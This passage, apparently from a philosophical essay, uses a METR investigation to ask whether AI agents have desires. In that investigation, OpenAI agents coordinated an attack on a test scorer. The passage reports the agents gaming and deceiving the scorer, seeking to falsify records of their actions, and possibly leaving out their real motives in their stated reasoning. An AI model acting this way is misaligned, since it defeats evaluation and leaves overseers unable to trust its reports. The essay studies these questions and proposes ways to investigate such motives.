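This helps the case for beliefs more than the case for desires. To predict the next line of a murder mystery, a network may have to represent what the murderer wants, but the novelist also had to do that without wanting to kill anyone. The case for desires is stronger for models that developers have also trained by reinforcement learning, because the objection that a model was only trained to predict the next word no longer applies to them.

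The explanation by prediction also has trouble meeting the second condition. It is simpler because it leaves out wants, but simplicity decides between two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good. "The agents were predicting the next word" fits the break-in, but it would have fitted equally well if they had handed in their answers and stopped. If they wanted to pass and believed the scorer would reject their answers, we would expect some kinds of behavior and not others. A complete calculation from the weights would predict even more, but nobody who says that a model is just predicting words offers one.

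Grzankowski and colleagues accept that explanations that cite training sometimes compete with mental ones. Human writing is full of descriptions of conscious experience, so a model trained on it would produce such descriptions whether or not it had any experience. The same concern applies to written motives, because human writing is also full of people explaining what they want. An agent that writes "this will help my peers" might be continuing a familiar kind of story.

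### Motives in writing

A modern language model usually writes out some reasoning before it acts, and this reasoning becomes part of the input for its next steps. Much of METR's evidence about motives came from about 1,300 records that included such reasoning. If an agent wrote "I need to find out how the scorer works", the desire to find out may have produced both the sentence and the break-in. The sentence would then be another manifestation of the desire, and therefore good evidence of it.

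But an agent could also be wrong about its own motive, as Davidson's poisoner could. Researchers can test for this by giving a model a reason they know about and checking whether it mentions that reason. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question 100 times and picks C in 20 runs. The researchers then add a note to the file marking C as correct, and in another 100 runs the model picks C 80 times. The note accounts for about 60 of those 80 answers. If the model's reasoning mentions the note in only 15 runs, then it has left out what changed its answer in at least 45 of those 60.

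A model can pass this test on one question and fail it on another, so the results would be only a rough guide to how far to trust the OpenAI agents. METR's investigation provides some evidence that they were candid, since they wrote openly about cheating. Many looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, but they didn't seem interested in falsifying their reasoning, which a scorer with full access would also have seen. METR isn't sure why. One possibility it mentions is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, so they may never have learned to care how it looks. Even if the agents were candid, they could have been wrong about why they acted, as people can be.

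The investigators also relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the agents' reasoning. METR warns that the model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators had no time to check its count of motives carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had been misleading about the others. If it took each agent's stated reason at face value, then 60% is the share of agents that wrote mainly about the scorer. That share measures what moved the agents only if their reasoning was accurate.

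Written reasoning can also be a cause. Once an agent has written that it needs to find out about the scorer, it reads that sentence at every later step, as the model in Smallville read the sentence about the party. The agent may have first written the sentence as a guess, or repeated it from another agent's message, and the sentence may then have kept it working toward that goal for hours. In that case, the reasoning would be part of the basis of the desire.

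To find out, an investigator could stop an agent halfway, delete every sentence about the scorer, and let it continue. If it went back to its original task, the sentences had been sustaining the desire. If it soon wrote similar sentences and resumed the attack, the desire had some other basis, perhaps in the weights together with the task instructions. METR could not try this on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut that model off after the attack.

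### What an investigator should look for

The accounts of desire that implied the same way to cancel the party imply different ways to investigate the break-in. Someone might claim, for example, that an agent joined in because it wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

| If a desire is | the claim is true if | so an investigator should |
|---|---|---|
| identical with its basis | some state of the agent's weights, activations and notes is the desire, and led it to join | look for that state inside the agent |
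| inert but explanatory | the desire made it very likely that some state would lead the agent to join | see whether agents with the desire act alike, whatever is inside them |
| a difference-maker | the agent would have stayed out without the desire | find or create similar agents without it |
| a structuring cause | past rewards explain why an unsolvable task sends the agent looking for the scorer | study how OpenAI trained it |

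The table makes the accounts look more opposed than they are. An identity theorist, who identifies the desire with its basis, would also like to know what happens without it, and steering experiments like those on Gemma would help answer both questions. But if nobody ever found a common state inside the agents, an identity theorist would have to doubt that they shared a desire, while Jackson and Pettit would not.

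METR's count of motives is weakest as evidence that the desire made a difference, because all 100 agents in it had joined the attack. Even if 97 of them were interested in the scorer, we need to compare them with agents that stayed out. Of 533 agents already in contact with one another when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined, so at most 53 did not. If nearly all of those agents were interested in the scorer too, that interest would not explain why some agents joined and others stayed out. One agent that refused called the attack "malicious activity", but it may have wanted to pass as much as the others did.

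Still, perhaps none of the agents would have joined without the interest in the scorer. An investigator could test this by rerunning the agents in a sealed copy of the test and truthfully telling half of them that only the answer counts. Agents that want to pass should submit the answers they have worked out. Agents that want to help others should first tell them the news. Agents that like exploring, or that join in whatever others are doing, should carry on much as before.

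This experiment changes what the agents believe, but a simpler habit of obeying the latest information about scoring could also produce the predicted behavior. A second experiment could change what they stand to gain, by convincing them that OpenAI will throw the scores away. If they still worked hard to deceive the scorer, they probably didn't want the score because of anything OpenAI would do with it. They might want the score itself, or training might have left them with a habit of getting past scorers that no longer depends on what a score is for.

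Knowing the training history would help decide between those two, but it lay outside METR's investigation. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to ask both what "motives" lie behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them. Suppose OpenAI's training had rewarded agents whenever an automated check passed, whether or not they had done the task properly. This would be a structuring cause of their interest in scorers, and it would explain why an unsolvable task led them to study the scorer instead of reporting that the task was unsolvable. The same interest should then appear in other tests with other instructions, and OpenAI would probably have to change the rewards to get rid of it.
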